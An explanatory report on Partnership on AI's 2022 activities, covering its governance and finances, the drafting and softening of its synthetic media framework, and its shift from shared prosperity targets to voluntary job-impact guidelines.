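# Partnership on AI's 2022 Annual Report: synthetic media, shared prosperity and data workers

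## The report and the organisation behind it

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a San Francisco nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups to write voluntary guidance on developing and using artificial intelligence. It published *PAI's 2022 Annual Report* on 3 March 2023. In 2022, PAI worked mainly on three problems. One was synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video generated or modified, usually with AI. Another was how to spread AI's economic gains to workers and the public as well as owners, which PAI calls shared prosperity. The third was the treatment of people who label, clean and review data for AI systems, work known as data enrichment.

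PAI's web post for the 2022 report has only a title, a byline and a date, so readers have to work out what PAI did that year from its other posts, its 2021 and 2023 annual reports, and its tax filing.

### How PAI works

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind founded PAI in September 2016 to develop best practices for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives focused on AI challenges*. Early nonprofit members included UNICEF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Organisations can apply at any time to become members, which PAI calls Partners, and the board of directors must approve each application. For-profit Partners then make a yearly charitable contribution.

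Partnership on AI (PAI) describes its governance rules on a web page, *Transparency and Governance*, where it also argues that it is independent. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. At first, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, and Google and DeepMind shared one. PAI recruited six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy to match them. The board approves the overall research strategy and oversees the organisation, but directors do not decide what a project concludes. PAI says this protects findings that conflict with the founding companies' profit interests.

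Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) names fourteen directors, who are evenly split between companies and nonprofits only if OpenAI counts as a nonprofit. Seven come from Apple, Meta, Microsoft, DeepMind, Intel, Amazon and IBM. The other seven include one from OpenAI and people from the MacArthur Foundation, the Brookings Institution and the BBC. PAI did list OpenAI among its civil society Partners that year, presumably because a nonprofit then controlled the company.

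PAI takes its main corporate funding as general operating support, which is legally a charitable contribution with no earmark, so a company cannot use it to pay for a particular project or buy a service. Foundations can either support the whole organisation or fund a specific project with agreed outputs, as PAI explained in its report for 2021, *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021). The restriction on corporate funding makes it hard for a company to steer a single programme with its money, but it does less to reduce PAI's general dependence on companies, which can stop contributing if they dislike the direction of its work.

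PAI's staff and Partners can research a problem, draft recommendations and promote them, but PAI cannot make companies follow them. Joining PAI also does not commit a Partner to every guideline. For example, PAI asks organisations to sign up separately to the synthetic media rules.

That weakness was central to the public resignation of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that left PAI in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that it had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for civil society inside the partnership. Access Now doubted that PAI was having much effect on the companies, and PAI's account of its independence does not really address this complaint, since it cites rules on board seats and earmarks, which concern companies' influence over PAI's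 findings.

Four months after the resignation, Rebecca Finlay, then acting executive director of Partnership on AI (PAI), signed the opening letter of its 2020 annual report. Her letter did not mention the resignation. By the 2023 report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were also missing from the list of Partners. PAI gave no account of departures in that report.

### The four goals PAI set itself

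PAI revised its "theory of change" in 2021. The term means an organisation's explanation of how its activities should lead to the results it wants. In PAI's version, Partners suggest topics, join discussions and comment on drafts. PAI's staff identify trends, convene people, develop recommendations, promote them, and then measure and report. This work should produce meetings and useful resources, which should in turn advance four goals. Partnership on AI's 2021 report sorts the year's activities under them:

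- **Creating community.** PAI wants an international, inclusive and equitable membership. In 2021 it and the human rights group WITNESS held two meetings with journalists, activists and researchers in Africa and South America, on who should have access to tools that detect manipulated media.
- **Informing the public.** The aim is a public that better understands AI's effects on society. PAI counted 57 speaking engagements and published a series on why people leave AI jobs, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former technology workers.
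- **Encouraging policy innovation.** Here PAI wants governments to adopt new policies. It answered two requests for information from the US government, and it called for "shared prosperity targets", verifiable criteria that AI companies would have to meet to support workers.
- **Fostering changes in practice.** This goal covers PAI's Partners and the wider field. PAI published recommendations on releasing AI research responsibly and on buying data enrichment services, along with a library of resources on documenting machine learning systems.

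PAI planned to put this framework into operation in 2022. It chose the goals itself before that work began, so it is fair to judge the year against them. PAI has more control over some goals than others, because it can recruit Partners and give talks itself but depends on governments to change policy and on companies to change how they build products. The evidence for 2021 is weakest on the fourth goal, for which PAI cited an editorial in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The editorial praised PAI's advice on publishing research and pointed to the journal's new requirement for ethical impact statements. But the journal had contributed to the advice, so the editorial is weak evidence of PAI's influence on others.

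### Size and finances in 2022

PAI's membership shrank slightly in the years before 2022. It had over 100 Partners according to Partnership on AI's *2019 Annual Report* (2021), then 98 in the report for 2020 and 95 in the report for 2021. Of those 95, 53 were nonprofits, 24 academic institutions, 15 companies and 3 media organisations. Most (68) were in the United States or Canada, one was in Africa and none was in South America.

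The number of Partners grew again in 2022. In an undated post, Partnership on AI (PAI) welcomed six organisations, including the Associated Press and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and put the total at over 100. On 20 December it announced five more, including the United Nations Population Fund and MITRE, a US research nonprofit. PAI did not give an exact total in either post, but it added twelve Partners in 2023 and reported 119 for that year, so it must have had about 107 at the end of 2022, or a few more if some left during 2023.

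ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a database entry that reproduces PAI's tax filings, lists 2022 revenue of $6,581,231 and expenses of $8,001,974, a deficit of about $1.4 million. The 2021 deficit was about $2.5 million, on revenue of $6.0 million and expenses of $8.5 million. PAI narrowed the deficit by raising 9% more and spending 6% less.

| Year | Partners | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
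|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 100 | $6.1m | $7.2m | $12.8m |
| 2020 | 98 | $7.7m | $8.5m | $12.0m |
| 2021 | 95 | $6.0m | $8.5m | $9.6m |
| 2022 | about 107 (estimate) | $6.6m | $8.0m | $8.1m |
| 2023 | 119 | $6.5m | $8.0m | $6.6m |
| 2024 | 128 | $9.0m | $8.4m | $7.2m |

PAI ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023. The deficits were less serious than they look, because PAI partly funded itself from an earlier surplus. The founding companies had made multi-year grants, and across 2017 and 2018 PAI recorded $17.7 million of revenue while spending only $3.8 million. Its reserve fell from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $8.1 million at the end of 2022, and it returned to surplus in 2024.

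Membership dues brought in $4.6 million in 2022, or 70% of all revenue, according to excerpts from the filing in Intellispect's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Other contributions and grants came to $1.2 million, and the rest was mainly rent and fees for services. The form groups dues with gifts and grants, which fits PAI's description of dues as charitable contributions. PAI says for-profit Partners must contribute every year, so companies probably paid most of the $4.6 million.

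PAI, which had 37 employees, spent $8.0 million in 2022, more than half of it on salaries. It also paid for outside expertise, including $162,375 for programme consulting from MITRE, which joined as a Partner in December.

### The year's other work

PAI also worked on several smaller projects in 2022 alongside its three main programmes. In June, it published five recommendations for local newsrooms on adopting AI ethically, and a statement on privacy after the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion. New directors joined the board in August and September. In the autumn, PAI published posts on workers' views of AI in the workplace, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a response to the Federal Trade Commission on commercial surveillance. In October, it described the first pilot of ABOUT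 ML, its project to make documentation of machine learning systems an industry norm. Its partner in the pilot was UNOCHA, the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid. In December, PAI published a survey of AI tools for local newsrooms. It also had a programme on inclusive research, which concerns how AI developers can involve the communities their systems affect. Tina Park became the programme's first head in November 2021, and in 2023 the programme launched a Global Task Force for Inclusive AI.

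Some of this work laid the groundwork for later publications. The newsroom material preceded a ten-step guide to adopting AI, which PAI published in November 2023. PAI opened its draft synthetic media rules to comment in *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct*, and they became a finished framework four days before the annual report came out. Counting only what PAI completed in 2022 would therefore undervalue that year's work.

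### What PAI's annual reports measure

An annual report like this is better evidence of what PAI did than of whether it had an effect. PAI knows how many meetings it held and how many papers it published. To learn whether a guideline changed a product, it would need information from inside the company and some idea of what the company would have done without the guideline. Companies have little reason to volunteer either, and PAI has no power to make them.

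The figures PAI chose to publish reflect this. For 2020 it counted 46 talks and 28 workshops. Its 2023 report gives many more figures, grouped under the same four goals as in 2021. Under community, PAI counted 910 participants in virtual meetings and 667 in person. Under public information it counted more than 970,000 social media impressions, and under policy it counted briefings and submissions to governments. For changes in practice, the goal most relevant to Access Now's criticism, it counted areas of focus, new resources, more than 6,600 downloads and more than 40 supporters or endorsers. Someone who downloads a guideline may never use it. An endorsement means more, because it puts an organisation's name to a standard that others can hold it to, but it is still a statement of intent. The closest thing to an effect in the 2023 report is a single case, OpenAI's commitment to follow PAI's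 guidelines on data workers.

Failures are hard to find in these documents. In the 2021 report, PAI invited readers to look back on "some of our greatest successes". It did not discuss the drop from 98 Partners to 95, and it described its types of funding without giving sums. The 2023 report breaks down $8 million of expenditure but gives no income, so it does not show that PAI spent $1.5 million more than it received. In 2021 PAI also wrote that it was developing the shared prosperity targets. Two years later it presented guidelines on shared prosperity but did not mention the targets.

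Finlay's letter in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024* has the same tone. She wrote that PAI had connected with more than 1,000 experts and grown to 128 Partners in 16 countries. That was one country fewer than in 2023, which matters because PAI's first goal is an international community.

None of this is unusual for a charity that writes partly for its donors. PAI did make itself easier to check by ending the account of each main programme in its 2023 report with a plan for the following year. It planned to publish detailed case studies of how organisations had applied the synthetic media framework, and to update its safety guidance for openly available AI models. It also planned to work with labour organisers and companies to get more organisations to adopt the shared prosperity guidelines, and to develop standards for the fair treatment of data workers.

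## How the synthetic media rules were drafted

PAI began working on synthetic media in 2018, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025). Claire Leibowicz led the work, which included helping to govern Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition for software that spots AI-manipulated video.

Partnership on AI (PAI) started writing rules for the industry in March 2022. That month, a fake video in which Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to urge surrender to Russia began circulating online. Within weeks, people were filling social media with mostly playful images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. PAI cited both in its call for public comments to show that the same technology could be used to make art or to affect a war.

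Partnership on AI (PAI) held seven convenings and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders, including technology platforms, news organisations, human rights groups, academics and start-ups, before it published the third version of its text, the *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022). It took comments until 9 September, asking the public how to handle consent, how much disclosure was enough, whether the Code should apply to children, and how to make the Code more concrete.

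PAI dates the work from January 2022 in an FAQ on *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, its website for the finished rules. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and more than 50 organisations took part. PAI deliberately limited the role of policymakers and calls itself "the primary arbiter" of the wording. Participants could therefore argue for a clause, but PAI's staff decided what went in. PAI's 2023 annual report describes the result, but its only detail about the drafting is the number of organisations involved.

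In its call for comments, PAI promised a launch in "the later half of 2022" in one paragraph and in early 2023 in another. It published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* on 27 February 2023, calling it a framework and no longer a code of conduct.

### What PAI asks of each role

The framework has twenty numbered practices. Three apply to everyone: working together against harmful uses, researching what separates responsible uses from harmful ones, and taking reasonable steps when someone uses synthetic media to cause harm. PAI divides the rest among builders, creators and distributors. Some organisations, such as social media platforms that also offer AI editing tools, have more than one role.

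Builders make the technology, and they range from AI companies to open-source developers and app stores. PAI asks them to be open about their tools' capabilities and risks, to publish a policy on acceptable use, and to give users ways to disclose that content is synthetic. Disclosure can be direct, such as a label or spoken notice for the audience, or indirect, through a signal inside the file. PAI also asks builders to make their best efforts to put indirect signals into their models and outputs.

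Creators include film studios, advertisers, activists and hobbyists. They should disclose synthetic elements, especially where not knowing about them would change how people perceive the content. They should also tell audiences how they got consent from the people they depict.

PAI divides distributors into two groups. Active distributors, such as broadcasters, mostly choose and publish their own material. They should correct mistakes promptly, label synthetic content clearly and make sure the people in it consented. Passive distributors, such as social media platforms, mostly host other people's posts. They should look for harmful synthetic media, then label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. They should also teach users what the platform allows.

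Parts of the industry were already working on disclosure. Adobe had started its Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019. Adobe and Microsoft also helped start C2PA, an open standard that uses signed metadata to record how someone made and edited a file. PAI spokesperson Aimee Bataclan told Axios in *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023) that the framework complements such work and goes further by also covering consent and harmful uses.

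### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft and the final text share a structure and list nearly the same harms, from fraud to non-consensual sexual imagery, but their obligations differ considerably.

| Subject | Draft, summer 2022 | Final text, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "we will operate in an ethical and responsible way" | Organisations "will seek to advance ethical and responsible behavior" |
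| Builders: disclosure | Require disclosure where ignorance of the synthesis would affect the content's impact | Take steps to provide disclosure tools for creators and distributors |
| Builders: data | Share relevant data from their tools with detection efforts | Support research on what data to collect and report |
| Creators: consent | Ensure informed consent from the people they depict | Tell audiences how they got consent, except for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive uses |
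| Distributors: disclosure | Disclose synthetic elements in media they created or introduced | Disclose third-party synthetic content that they confidently detect |
| Distributors: consent | Publishers and platforms both ensure consent to distribution | Only publishers do |
| Publishers: labelling | Avoid unattributed synthetic media, and avoid misrepresenting sources in order to deceive | Also label harmful fakes in news reports so clearly that no reasonable viewer could think them real |
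| Platforms: statistics | Publish detection rates, error rates and what happens to detected content | No equivalent |
| Builders' and distributors' policies | Adhere to, enforce and report on them | Seek to enforce them, with no duty to report |
| Supporters' reporting | No equivalent | Contribute a case example every year |

The loss of the platform statistics is probably the most important change. Under the draft, platforms would have published how often their systems wrongly flagged real content, how often they missed synthetic content, and a representative sample of their decisions. Outsiders could have used this information to check the platforms' work. The new duty to disclose third-party content is worded more strictly, but it applies only when a platform is confident in its detection. A platform with poor detection would therefore have little to label, and outsiders would not know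 this without the statistics.

PAI gave reasons for some of the softening. It compared the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws", because it thought the field was moving too fast for fixed rules. The draft called for disclosure that "is resilient to manipulation or forgery", whereas the final text calls for disclosure that "strives toward resilience", with a note that durable disclosure is an unsolved research problem. The new clause on data sharing treats which data to share as an open question and mentions the need to balance transparency with privacy. The draft had already made data sharing subject to privacy, so this only partly explains the change. PAI did not explain in the FAQ or the launch announcement why it dropped the platform statistics.

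The final text also adds a section on governance, in which PAI states that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations" and describes the practices as suggestions. Organisations that formally join, known as framework supporters, take part in PAI's discussions and must give PAI the yearly case example.

### The Zelensky video under both texts

The fake Zelensky video appeared in March 2022, before either text existed, but it shows what the changes would mean in practice. Suppose the forger used a commercial tool and posted the video on social media, and a broadcaster then picked it up.

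Under the draft, the toolmaker, as a builder, would have required disclosure, made its best efforts to embed a signal in the file, shared data with people working on detection, and reported on how it enforced its use policy. Under the final text, it would still try to embed the signal and enforce the policy, but it would only have to offer the forger a way to disclose and would not have to share its data.

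The forger is in the creator role, and would have broken either version of the rules by faking Zelensky without consent or a label. The exception for satire would not cover a video meant to make soldiers surrender. But a propagandist would never have signed up to the rules, so most of the protection has to come from people in the other two roles.

The draft's disclosure clause applied to the platform only for media it had itself created or introduced. The platform would have had to act on the video under another clause, which covered content that was both "intentionally misleading and harmful". The final text is stronger here. The platform should disclose that the video is synthetic once it confidently detects this, and should act once it knows that harmful synthetic media is on its service, without having to establish anyone's intent. Under the final text, it would no longer publish figures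 on how many similar videos it had missed.

The broadcaster's duties also grew. Under both texts, it should correct the record if it aired the clip as real. Under the final text, it should also label the clip clearly when reporting on the hoax, so that a viewer who sees only a few seconds does not mistake it for a real speech.

The final text would therefore protect ordinary viewers somewhat better if companies followed it, but researchers and regulators would find it harder to check whether they did.

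### Supporters and their case studies

Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch, according to PAI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*: Adobe, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app company Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, and three synthetic media start-ups, Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023 and Google in July, according to PAI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*. Five more nonprofits, academic groups and companies brought the total to 18 in PAI's 2023 report, and it was still 18 in 2025.

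PAI had also promised to publish vignettes alongside the Code, applying it to real cases. The draft twice called them "forthcoming", but PAI published the final text without them. The supporters' case studies, which began to appear a year later, served much the same purpose, although the companies mostly chose and described their own examples.

PAI published 16 case studies in 2024. The ten launch supporters each contributed one in March, and PAI wrote an eleventh, on elections. Five more followed in November, from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn, Truepic and researchers at Stanford (Partnership on AI, 2024). By mid-2025 Google, Code for Africa and Meedan had added theirs, so each supporter had contributed one. Supporters were meant to contribute every year, but PAI's website lists no second case study from any launch supporter.

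Meta's case study describes how it changed its label for synthetic content. In May 2024 Meta began labeling such content "Made with AI", but the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of the people who had posted it. Meta changed the label to "AI info" to cover content either made or edited with AI. Partnership on AI attributes the change to user feedback in its summary, so the case is not evidence that the framework influenced Meta. It does show a gap in the rules, which tell companies to disclose synthetic content without saying how much AI editing makes something synthetic. PAI had noted this gap two months before Meta introduced the first label, in *From Principles to Practices* (2024), its analysis of the first eleven cases.

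Unlike most supporters, D-ID named a particular decision in its statement that it said the framework had influenced. D-ID had produced videos in which murdered victims of domestic violence appear to speak. The victims could not consent, so the company approached their families, who helped to write the scripts. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, a D-ID manager credited the framework with guiding the company to consult the families, experts on domestic violence and a law firm. This claim comes from a supporter in a PAI press release, and the framework has no specific guidance on consent for the dead.

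The two broadcasters reached opposite decisions on using AI to hide people's identities. The BBC replaced the faces of interviewees in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. It told viewers about this at the start and added a caption whenever an altered face appeared. CBC News considered using AI to protect a source but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences did not yet understand the technology well enough. Both choices are compatible with the framework, which gives guidance on using synthetic media openly but lets broadcasters decide whether to use it.

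### Criticism of voluntary rules

Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review (2023) at the launch that it was important to start a conversation about responsible use, but that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI who had contributed to the framework, hoped it would give companies the key things to look out for as they adopted the technology.

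WITNESS, which had been involved from the start, wrote the day after the launch that the framework was not a legal one and did not remove the need for legislation, internal policies and other means of enforcement. It called the framework "just one step" towards enforceable principles based on human rights.

In *From Principles to Practices*, PAI acknowledged that critics often accuse companies of promoting voluntary rules to stave off regulation, and conceded, "This is often true." But governments had not produced specific rules that could keep up with the technology, and organisations wanted guidance. PAI argued that it could test policies in practice and pass the lessons to regulators. It admitted that it could not force anyone to follow the practices. To address this weak accountability, it could insist that supporters publish case studies describing how they were approaching the practices.

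This answer has some merit, since a published case study gives civil society groups something specific to challenge. But PAI used an open-ended template that let companies write about either a single hard decision or general policy, and it had to push them for more detail. PAI also wanted companies to record how they handled borderline content, but concluded that a voluntary exercise would probably not get them to do so at scale. A company can satisfy the reporting duty by picking a flattering example, but it could not easily have made itself look good with the error rates in the draft.

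Leibowicz later interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part in PAI's synthetic media projects, and ten policymakers who had not. One industry participant saw voluntary guidelines as an important first step towards agreement, which legislators could build on. Another, who had worked on voluntary commitments, said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind" and that it was very difficult "without any teeth". Leibowicz, a PAI employee who had led both projects, acknowledged that interviewees who had taken part probably favoured this way of working, which gives the second participant's criticism more weight.

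The record of other voluntary rules is more mixed than Farid's remark suggests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. The average score on watermarking and provenance was 92%, and 14 companies got full marks, so companies will sometimes adopt disclosure technology even when the law does not require it. It is harder to credit PAI for this, because only five of those 14 supported its framework, and the other nine, including Amazon, IBM and Nvidia, did just as well. High scores also do not prove that the technology helps anyone. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) warns that without enforceable standards or independent oversight, such commitments can become "symbolic compliance", in which companies signal safety without giving regulators much they can use.

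### The framework in 2025 and 2026

PAI said in the framework that it planned to review the text every year, and in the FAQ it promised to revise it every year. In March 2024 it listed changes for future versions, including the use of more than one disclosure method at a time, guidance on consent for dead or missing people, and a clearer threshold for when content is synthetic enough to need a label. In August 2026 the website still carried the twenty practices of February 2023, so PAI may have reviewed them but had not made the promised revisions.

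PAI put its new thinking into separate publications instead. One of them, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025), draws recommendations from all 18 supporters' case studies. PAI now advised companies to give more context than an "AI or not" label provides. It also called for regular compliance reports and suggested that companies consider outside verification where the stakes are high. This partly restored what PAI had removed from the draft in 2022, though again only as advice.

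Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes PAI using its experience with synthetic media to start new work on how AI affects human connection and trust.

PAI also took the framework's ideas to the European Union, where it joined a working group on a code of practice for AI-generated content. The code is voluntary but is meant to help companies comply with the binding transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. In *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*, PAI objected that the drafters had removed a provision for building indirect disclosure into AI models themselves, even though the idea "had broad buy-in in 2023 from key players". PAI's own voluntary framework asks builders to do the same.

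At least one launch supporter, Synthesia, linked PAI's work directly to the European rules. In *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-Generated Content*, the company wrote that PAI's framework had helped shape its thinking on disclosure, consent and provenance. To comply with the AI Act, it planned to attach C2PA signals to relevant videos so that platforms and fact-checkers could identify them as AI-generated.

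## The Shared Prosperity Initiative: from targets to guidelines

PAI's work on jobs, much like its synthetic media rules, began with commitments that outsiders could check and ended with advice. PAI announced the AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative in June 2020, according to Partnership on AI's *Step 1*, and set up a steering committee that September. Members included the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, Damon Silvers of the AFL-CIO (the main US federation of trade unions), and staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind. The committee met nine times before PAI published its plan, *Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity* (2021), usually called the Agenda.

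### The case for steering AI

An AI system can take over workers' tasks or make workers more productive. PAI argued in the Agenda that the choices of developers, employers and governments influence which of these happens. It wanted companies to invest more in some kinds of AI and less in others, without slowing AI down or ruling out automation.

The argument starts from the fact that most people live on wages. If technology reduces the demand for labour, employment or pay falls. Workers also lose bargaining power, so the remaining jobs may get worse. PAI cited research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that since 1987 machines had taken over paid tasks faster than new paid tasks had appeared. In the four decades after the Second World War, the two rates had been roughly equal.

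Automation can still help workers if it makes the economy much more productive, because people then have more money to spend on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout kiosks, which displace workers without raising productivity much.

PAI gave several reasons why companies might build too much of this technology. The US taxes labour more heavily than capital. AI researchers often measure progress by whether a system beats humans at a task, which favours products that replace people. Investors prefer companies that do not rely heavily on employees, and managers choose workplace software that other people have to use. A company that cuts jobs keeps the savings, while workers and their communities bear much of the cost. This last reason is probably the strongest, because it applies even when companies judge their own interests correctly.

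But PAI also argued that AI that complements workers could be more profitable, citing evidence that businesses using AI to increase revenue were more likely to see gains than those using it to cut costs. If complementary AI is usually more profitable, companies should move towards it without much outside pressure. Otherwise, a company that voluntarily chose it would lose money to less scrupulous competitors. PAI replied that employers can only buy what developers sell, and that complementary AI is harder to invent and riskier to bring to market. This could explain why the market is slow to adopt it, but the difficulty and risk also give each developer a reason to let someone else go first.

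### Why developers may not know their effect on jobs

Even a well-meaning developer would struggle to tell which kind of product it was building. The simplest measure in the Agenda is labour's share, which is what an organisation pays its workers divided by the value it adds. Suppose a retailer adds $100 million of value and pays $60 million in wages. After it adopts an AI system, the value it adds rises to $150 million and wages rise to $75 million. Workers are paid more in total, but labour's share has fallen from 60% to 50%, so the owners have gained proportionately more than the workers.

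If the retailer cuts prices and sells more, its suppliers may hire, while its competitors may lay people off. How much the economy gains from layoffs depends on how quickly the workers find other productive jobs. PAI acknowledged that these indirect effects can be the largest and are harder to predict.

*AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposed a framework for comparing the labour demand an AI system creates with the demand it displaces. Katya Klinova led PAI's work on labour, and Anton Korinek is an economist who sat on the steering committee. In a conference summary, they conceded that the assessment is difficult "because of multiple interacting effects".

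A developer who counts only the tasks its robots will take over can wrongly predict that employment will fall. In *AI and Job Quality*, PAI researcher Stephanie Bell (2022) noted that companies had been automating warehouses since the 1950s, yet US warehousing and storage employed more than 1.8 million people, over 2.5 times as many as a decade earlier. Automation had lowered costs, and consumers had bought more. The employment figure does not show whether the technology was good for workers overall, since it leaves out any jobs that shops lost to online retailers.

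### What the targets would have required

PAI proposed shared prosperity targets, under which AI companies would commit to creating good jobs and not destroying them. It took the idea from targets for cutting carbon emissions. Companies could adopt the targets voluntarily, or governments could push them to. In PAI's announcement of the Agenda, Klinova said the aim was to "institute accountability for the jobs improved or worsened, created or eliminated".

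The targets had to be public, consistent with existing standards and grounded in the best available evidence. They also had to be verifiable, so that anyone could establish "unambiguously" whether a company was making meaningful progress. They would cover the number of jobs, pay and job quality, with separate results for groups such as women or workers without degrees. PAI also wanted them to include suppliers and customers, because otherwise a company could look good by outsourcing its worst-paid work.

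PAI had good reason to insist on verification, since many AI companies already described their products as helping workers. It warned that such claims could hide exploitative products unless companies backed them with measurable commitments. But the Agenda mostly listed questions PAI still had to answer, including which measures to use and how far down the supply chain a company's responsibility should go.

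### The 2022 study of frontline workers

The programme's main publication in 2022 was Bell's study, which PAI released on 28 September. Bell wanted to know how AI had changed the jobs of people who used it every day. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 78 workers kept diaries in text, voice and video, and 47 of them also gave interviews.

| Place | Job | Diaries | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
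| India | Customer service agents | 20 | 11 |
| A country in sub-Saharan Africa | Data annotators | 41 | 28 |
| United States | Warehouse workers | 17 | 8 |

Many of the workers liked some of the technology. A strong majority of the annotators, who outlined objects in images and videos to train AI, preferred software that drew part of the outline. In US warehouses, robots that fetched items could save workers from walking 10 or 20 miles a day, although some workers missed the exercise.

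But workers at all three sites largely agreed that AI had made their jobs less intellectually challenging. Some annotators who had thought of drawing outlines as a craft now spent more of their time fixing the software's mistakes. Bell saw this as evidence against the hope that AI will free people for more creative work, at least while companies can still only partly automate a job.

The worst harms came from monitoring. One American worker described software that timed each task and tracked when she went to the bathroom. Her employer often fired people who fell behind, so she and some other workers gave up safe lifting techniques to keep pace. Bell pointed out that employers had monitored and rushed workers long before AI, which should make these harms easier to foresee.

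How AI affected workers depended a lot on management. The Indian agents used software that suggested solutions during calls and warned them when a conversation was becoming heated. Some employers let agents ignore advice they thought was wrong, while others expected them to follow it in nearly all cases. Agents who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the service they gave. This complicates the Agenda's emphasis on AI developers, because similar software could be helpful or oppressive depending on the employer.

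Bell also concluded that companies were missing useful ideas by consulting workers too late or too narrowly. One annotator wanted to set aside the images the software had got wrong and correct them together. The annotator had not suggested this to managers or developers, because the job was to make the tool more effective, not to redesign the work.

The study is good evidence of how AI can affect a job, but it cannot show how common these effects are. More than half the participants worked for one African company, which had introduced them to PAI. These workers were testing its software without the strict performance targets that some colleagues had, so they may have seen the technology at its best. However, PAI promised them confidentiality and did not give the company their individual answers. It recruited the Indian and American workers independently of their employers.

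Later survey evidence fits Bell's point about consultation. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) describes this pattern among employees in general. The link may not be causal, since employers who consult their staff about AI may also treat them better in other ways.

### How targets became guidelines

PAI was still pursuing targets when it published Bell's study. Bell wrote that PAI was leading an effort to develop "commitments and targets" for AI's effects on job quality, along with tools to help organisations meet them. The following May, in *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, Klinova and Bell (2023) described the lessons of three years' work. They did not mention the targets and wrote instead about "soft" norms that companies would adopt voluntarily.

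The final product, Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), came out in June of that year. In its account of the Guidelines' origins, PAI cites the Agenda as its research plan but does not mention the targets. PAI does not explain the change from targets to guidelines there, and Klinova and Bell did not explain it in their brief. Two plausible explanations are that effects on jobs are hard to measure and that it is hard to get companies to accept binding numbers, but both are guesses.

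The Guidelines contain two tools. The first is a job impact assessment, a checklist of 10 "signals of opportunity", such as the creation of new paid tasks, and 18 "signals of risk", such as less predictable schedules for workers. The second is a set of recommended practices, 15 for organisations that create AI and 17 for those that use it, along with suggestions for policymakers, unions and workers. PAI asks both kinds of organisation to commit publicly to identifying, disclosing and reducing the risk of severe harm to the labour market. It also asks employers to stay neutral when workers try to unionise.

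PAI defines shared prosperity here by the availability and quality of formal jobs, so the informal jobs a system creates, such as unregistered street trading, do not offset the formal jobs it destroys. When a system benefits one group and harms another, PAI suggests giving more weight to the group that is more vulnerable and has less power over the decision.

Assessors do not need to make a precise forecast. Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, the assessment instructions, tells them to mark a signal as present when in doubt. PAI's *Learn About the Guidelines* explains that a signal is an early indicator and does not guarantee that a system will help or harm.

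### A hypothetical assessment

Imagine a company that is developing software for call centres. The software drafts replies to customers' emails, having learned from agents' old emails, and ranks the agents by speed. An assessor might mark these signals:

| Feature | Signals of opportunity | Signals of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | Boosts productivity; opens the job to people who write less well | Eliminates core tasks; reduces autonomy |
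| Learning from old emails | None | Uses data collected without consent or compensation |
| Ranking agents | None | Enables detailed monitoring; influences pay and dismissals; speeds up work without other changes |

Under the recommendations, the developer should work with agents to reduce these risks. It might drop the ranking and pay agents for the use of their emails. It should also explain the software to them and let them opt out of data collection. The call centre should share the productivity gains with its staff.

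These changes would make the product better for the agents who keep their jobs. But suppose the call centre has 200 agents. It could keep them all and use the software to answer more emails, or it could dismiss 80 of them. The developer's checklist would be the same in both cases, because the developer completed it before the call centre decided. A shared prosperity target would have required someone to count the jobs afterwards.

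The checklist is more practical than the targets, since a developer can remove a surveillance feature without modelling the whole economy. It is also much easier to satisfy. The rule about doubtful cases makes risks hard to overlook, but it also lets an optimistic company claim many opportunities.

### Objections to the approach

Bell made a strong case against relying on companies' goodwill in her 2022 study. She expected that "few businesses will voluntarily shoulder the whole of these changes" and concluded that governments would have to act where companies' interests diverged from workers' interests. Klinova and Bell argued that voluntary groups can test ideas for governments to adopt, an argument PAI later repeated for its synthetic media rules. For this to work, companies have to try the ideas and share the results.

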